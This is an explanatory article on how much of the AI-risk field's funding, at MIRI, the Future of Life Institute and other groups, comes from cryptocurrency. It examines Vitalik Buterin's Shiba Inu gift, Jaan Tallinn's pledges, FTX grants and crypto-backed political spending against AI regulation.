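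MIRI spent most of its money in those years on staff. In 2024, salaries were $4.3 million of its $6.5 million budget. ProPublica lists Yudkowsky's pay as $166,490 in 2021 and $599,970 in 2024. The increase somewhat strengthens the argument that he has a financial interest in MIRI's survival. The programmer Edward Kmett had already received a similar amount, $599,902, in 2021, when MIRI was still mainly a research group.

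By 2025 the largest share of the budget went to warning the public. That September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising in 2025, up from $250 in 2024. It earned $377,593 from book sales and royalties, but producing and promoting the book cost far more.

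### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. When it opened its December 2025 fundraiser, it expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves. MIRI tries to keep enough money for two years, and it planned a budget of about $8 million for 2026, so it needed $16 million and set a fundraising target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who keeps part of his wealth in cryptocurrency, offered to match the first $1.6 million.

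One commenter on the announcement asked for a list of MIRI's recent results and the cost of each, and suggested that its secrecy might suit large private donors better than the public. The same MIRI employee replied that MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual projects, most of which will probably fail, without justifying each one in detail. The employee said that people who want to pay for a specific, measurable result should give MIRI less. This helps explain why a few large gifts with few conditions have suited MIRI so well, since a donor who already trusts its judgment can pay for years of such experiments without MIRI having to persuade thousands of small donors.

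The fundraiser raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors. SFF's $1.6 million brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. More than half the donors were new, though returning donors gave 62% of the money. Nearly three-quarters of the donations arrived on or after 25 December.

MIRI describes its 2025 fundraiser as the most successful in its history, and cryptocurrency contributed very little to it. MIRI received only $118,510 in coins in all of 2025, so coins made up at most about 7% of what donors gave directly, unless some donors used intermediaries or sent their coins in January. In the 2017 fundraiser, the crypto share was 66%. Donations in ordinary money roughly doubled between the two fundraisers, from about $850,000 to at least $1.68 million.

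Even so, these donations would have covered less than three months of MIRI's spending at its 2025 rate. The blogger was right that small contributions could not fund MIRI in its present form.

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for money, but two large gifts early in the year made this less urgent. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million in January, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterward. Together with the fundraiser, the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The announcement mentions no plans for a fundraiser in December 2026.

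Moskovitz's gift brings the total from him and Open Philanthropy, which he mainly funds, to about $24.8 million, slightly more than the $24.3 million that MIRI received in cryptocurrency through 2025. If the January donor is the new Ethereum investor on MIRI's list, money from crypto still exceeds money from Facebook, at about $27.2 million.

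## How much of the wider field's money comes from crypto

Most of the cryptocurrency money in AI-risk work comes from one gift, the Shiba Inu coins (SHIB) that Vitalik Buterin gave to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2021. At their value when FLI received them, the coins make up 57% of the smaller of two funding totals that Weiss-Blatt has published for the field. The share is about 7% when counting only what FLI had clearly spent by the end of 2023. Including Jaan Tallinn's donations and the grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX would raise both percentages, by amounts that depend on what counts as crypto money.

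### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook shares. Its one known attempt to bring in a crypto fortune, the partnership with Ben Delo, produced nothing, so its funding is not crypto money in any of the three senses. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million.

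Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in the AI company Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If their shares pay for future grants, critics will have reason to ask about AI money in the field, but that is a separate question from crypto funding.

### How Buterin's coins reached FLI

The creators of SHIB sent Buterin about half of the coin's supply without asking him. They wanted to use his name in their marketing and, according to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, assumed he would never cash the coins out. Fortune (2021) dates the transfer to August 2020, but *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) dates it to 2021.

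By May 2021 the joke currencies in Buterin's wallet had peaked at roughly $13 billion on paper, but he could not have sold them for anything close to that. A quoted price is based on the small number of coins people are trading at the moment, and anyone who tries to sell half the supply will push the price down and run out of buyers.

Buterin wanted to get rid of the coins before the bubble burst. He sold what he could for ether and gave some of the proceeds to charity, including $50 million to GiveWell. He then divided the remaining SHIB equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for fighting Covid in India.

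The "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in the title of Malwa's article is therefore about twice what FLI could have received. CryptoRelief spent part of its half on medical infrastructure in India, and another part supported Balvi, Buterin's research initiative.

The Future of Life Institute's half was paid in crypto and was part of a crypto fortune, but an unusual one, because Buterin had neither bought nor earned the coins. The dollars came from whoever bought SHIB when FLI sold it, and few of those buyers can have meant to pay for work on existential risk. FLI partly acknowledged the buyers' role when it announced a $25 million grants program and thanked "the Shiba Inu community" along with Buterin.

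### $665 million or $500 million

*The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reported that FLI valued the gift at $665.8 million. Buterin has said that FLI sold its coins for roughly $500 million.

Both figures can be right, because one is the value on arrival and the other is the money from the sale. SHIB fell 33% after Buterin's donation, according to Fortune, so FLI was selling as the price fell. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects the organization's tax returns, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 and a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. FLI began the year with only $2.4 million, so nearly all of that loss must have come from Buterin's coins or from assets FLI bought with the proceeds. Subtracting the loss from the donation's value on arrival leaves about $542 million, reasonably close to Buterin's rounded figure.

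FLI lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to its *2023 financial statement*. After both losses, it had about $391 million left of the original $665.8 million.

### What FLI did with the money

FLI's accounts for 2022 record $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations. Together with that year's investment loss, the grants account for nearly all of the fall in FLI's net assets from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. Most of the grant money did not go to anyone working on AI. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift had moved to a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants later) and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets.

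FLI now funds itself from those reserves. Its 2024 tax return lists $21.1 million in contributions, but its *Finances* page reports only $85,000 in income from donors that year. Its *Audited Financial Statements* show that $21.05 million of the contributions arrived as investments, which explains the gap. The 2023 figures differ for the same reason. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* lists FLI's income that year as $624,714, and adding the $4.25 million that arrived as investments gives the $4,874,714 on its tax return.

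These investments are almost certainly Buterin's money, returned by the organizations that had been holding it. Adding up FLI's contributions year by year would therefore count about $25 million of his gift twice.

FLI's own spending has been small compared with the gift:

| Year | Spending | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16.1 million | $13.4 million in grants to three organizations |
| 2022 | $6.3 million, excluding grants | Programs and administration |
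| 2023 | $16.3 million | $9.2 million in grants, $2.6 million in payroll |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $7.3 million in grants, $3.6 million in payroll |

Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* gives the figure for the 2021 grants. The 2022 figure is too low, because some of the $372.7 million probably went to groups that used it. The donor-advised fund may also have made grants directly, which would not appear in FLI's accounts.

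FLI spent $1.9 million on marketing and communication in 2024, about twice as much as the year before. It spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, and Cumming said its status as a charity limits such spending to $1 million a year. Bordelon reported that FLI's lobbyists helped get rules on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI systems) into the European Union's AI Act, and that four groups FLI funded were advising the US government's AI Safety Institute.

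Critics have a stronger case with FLI than with MIRI. FLI received about $13.5 million from all its donors combined in the seven years before 2021, and Buterin's gift of SHIB was worth 49 times as much. The gift also matters to the question of who paid for FLI's pause letter of March 2023, because it covered nearly all of FLI's spending that year. Weiss-Blatt attributed nearly 90% of FLI's funds to Elon Musk, but that figure cannot include the SHIB. Buterin supplied about 97% of everything FLI had received by the end of 2023, with each donation valued when it arrived.

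### What Buterin expected

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that he had expected FLI to get only $10–25 million for the coins, because so few people were trading them. If so, the gift turned out to be 20 to 50 times as large as he expected. The SHIB donation is good evidence of where FLI's money came from, but not that a crypto billionaire decided to put half a billion dollars into warnings about AI.

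He also dislikes what FLI has done with it. Malwa reports that the broad plan that had persuaded him also included projects to promote peace and better public reasoning. He says FLI later made cultural and political campaigning its main method. By his account, FLI's explanation is that AI is advancing fast and somebody has to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets.

Buterin mainly objects to where such campaigns lead. FLI's approach to biological risk relies on building restrictions into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He considers this fragile because users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or retrain it to remove them. People who want the restrictions to hold will then be tempted to ban open-source AI, which anyone can modify, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world. He adds that governments usually exempt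 their own security agencies from such rules, even though those agencies are sometimes a source of the danger.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could reply that Buterin's alternative leaves the AI companies' lobbyists with little opposition. Buterin has praised some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration on "pro-human" AI that drew support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians. FLI says his gift was unconditional and that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

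FLI states that its donors do not influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who has been on its board since it was founded.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn is difficult to classify because he made his money at Skype but said in 2020 that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. His donations don't originate in crypto, but if his coins rose after he bought them, some of what he gives away is crypto profit. For example, if someone put $10 million from Skype into ether and it grew to $100 million, $90 million of that would be profit from ether. The same calculation is impossible for Tallinn without knowing what he bought and when, and his investments in Anthropic and Google DeepMind complicate it further.

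His pledge for 2020–2024 does show a connection between his giving and the crypto market. For 2024 he had promised at least 20,000 times the lowest price of ether that year, which was $2,100:

20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million

He gave $51 million, about 21% more than he had promised. If the price of ether had been half as high, the pledge would have required only $21 million. But the formula only set a minimum, and the extra $9 million suggests he also considered what he could afford or what seemed worth funding.

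Crypto prices plausibly affect how much Tallinn gives, but it would be misleading to say that crypto led him to the cause. Listing the whole $51 million beside Buterin's SHIB would also mislead, because it would imply that both men became rich in the same way.

On a podcast in November 2023, Tallinn said that after about a decade of supporting safety research, he no longer expected it to be ready in time, so he would focus instead on regulation, educating lawmakers and perhaps hiring lobbyists. This is a better example for critics of wealth held in crypto moving toward politics than MIRI's 2021 gifts.

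The most recent grants are even harder to classify by source. SFF was mainly Tallinn's fund until the 2026 round, which he and Moskovitz funded jointly. Money from that round may come from Facebook shares, from Skype money that was held in crypto for some years, or from both.

### FTX

Bankman-Fried's money was a crypto fortune in the plainest sense. Techdirt includes his FTX Future Fund among the sources of Weiss-Blatt's first total.

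The fund's announced grants overstate what AI-risk groups gained from it. When FTX collapsed, the fund closed before it had paid everything it had promised. FTX's bankruptcy managers then tried to recover money for the exchange's customers, including money that charities had already received. For example, if the fund announced a $1 million grant but paid only $400,000, and the managers later recovered $300,000 of that, the group would have kept $100,000.

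The possible error is larger than with Delo's share of MIRI's grant because it involves a whole fund. FTX did contribute to the field, but an estimate based on announcements can only be an upper limit.

### Weiss-Blatt's totals with and without FLI

Weiss-Blatt has published two totals for what effective altruist funders have spent on existential risk from AI, one of about $500 million since 2014 and one of $883 million. The first comes from public grant databases and covers Open Philanthropy, SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools money from many donors. It leaves out work on nearer concerns such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

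Neither figure included Buterin's gift to FLI. Weiss-Blatt corrected this in a post on X, saved on the page *Test Information Space*, by adding $665 million to each. She said this brought them closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The exact sums are $1.165 billion and $1.548 billion.

The table shows the FLI gift's share of each total under different ways of counting the gift. Each row adds the amount shown to Weiss-Blatt's original $500 million or $883 million, so the totals change too.

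| What counts as FLI's crypto money | Amount | Share of smaller total | Share of larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on arrival | $665 million | 57% | 43% |
| Money from the sale, by Buterin's estimate | $500 million | 50% | 36% |
| What was left after the losses of 2021 and 2022 | $391 million | 44% | 31% |
| FLI's spending from 2021 through 2023, excluding all 2022 grants | $39 million | 7% | 4% |

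The figures in the last row are probably too low. If a tenth of the $372.7 million that left FLI in 2022 went to groups that spent it, the amount spent would be about $76 million, and the shares would rise to 13% and 8%.

Spending seems the fairer basis for comparison. Weiss-Blatt's original totals count grants that funders have made, but FLI received the $665 million and put most of it aside. To treat Open Philanthropy the same way, she would also have to count the money that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna intend to give, and the crypto share would then fall sharply. FLI also works on nuclear war and other risks, so some of the gift should not count as AI money.

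A critic can reasonably object that money in reserve matters before anyone spends it. FLI can plan years ahead and hire staff without worrying about its next fundraiser, and other groups know that it can afford to pay them. This is a good reason to report the size of the reserve, but less of a reason to count it as spending alongside other funders' grants.

All the shares in the table assume that Weiss-Blatt's original totals contain no crypto money, which is wrong because they include FTX and SFF. Each $50 million of grants reclassified as crypto raises the share by about 4 percentage points in the top row of the smaller total and about 9 points in the bottom row. Tallinn gave about that much in 2024 alone, though that was after the period the first total covers. Counting wealth held in crypto could therefore give a share of spending much higher than 7%, while counting only fortunes made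 in crypto would add FTX and leave Tallinn out.

### Crypto money against AI regulation

Some of the money opposing AI regulation also comes from crypto investors. The clearest case is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against most AI safety rules. According to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*, its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in both crypto and AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that it raised $125 million in 2025. That is about seven times FLI's total spending in 2024.

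Most of the $125 million should not count as crypto money, by the same standard that keeps Tallinn's donations out of the "crypto fortune" column. Brockman became rich through AI, and Andreessen Horowitz has made money from many kinds of technology company.

The crypto industry's clearer contribution was a method of political spending. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs are closing in on the almonds* argues that, with a few exceptions, political donations bought little more than a politician's attention until crypto companies changed this in 2024. Their super PAC, Fairshake, supported friendly candidates and made it clear that it would spend heavily against hostile ones. White, a critic of the crypto industry, reports that crypto committees spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a leading advocate of stricter financial rules. Politicians who saw Brown lose might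 avoid offending the industry even if they never received money from it.

Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* describes AI companies adopting the same approach. The two industries' committees have also spent in the same races. White found that in Illinois' 2nd District, AI money supported one candidate while crypto money opposed that candidate's rival. Both helped the same candidate, but the crypto donors may have opposed the rival for reasons unrelated to AI policy.

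David Sacks, who blamed billionaire donors for public distrust of AI, has also launched an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. People with crypto wealth disagree about AI. Buterin's coins fund FLI's campaign for stricter rules, while Andreessen Horowitz funds a campaign against them. Buterin now thinks the regulation FLI wants could concentrate too much power.
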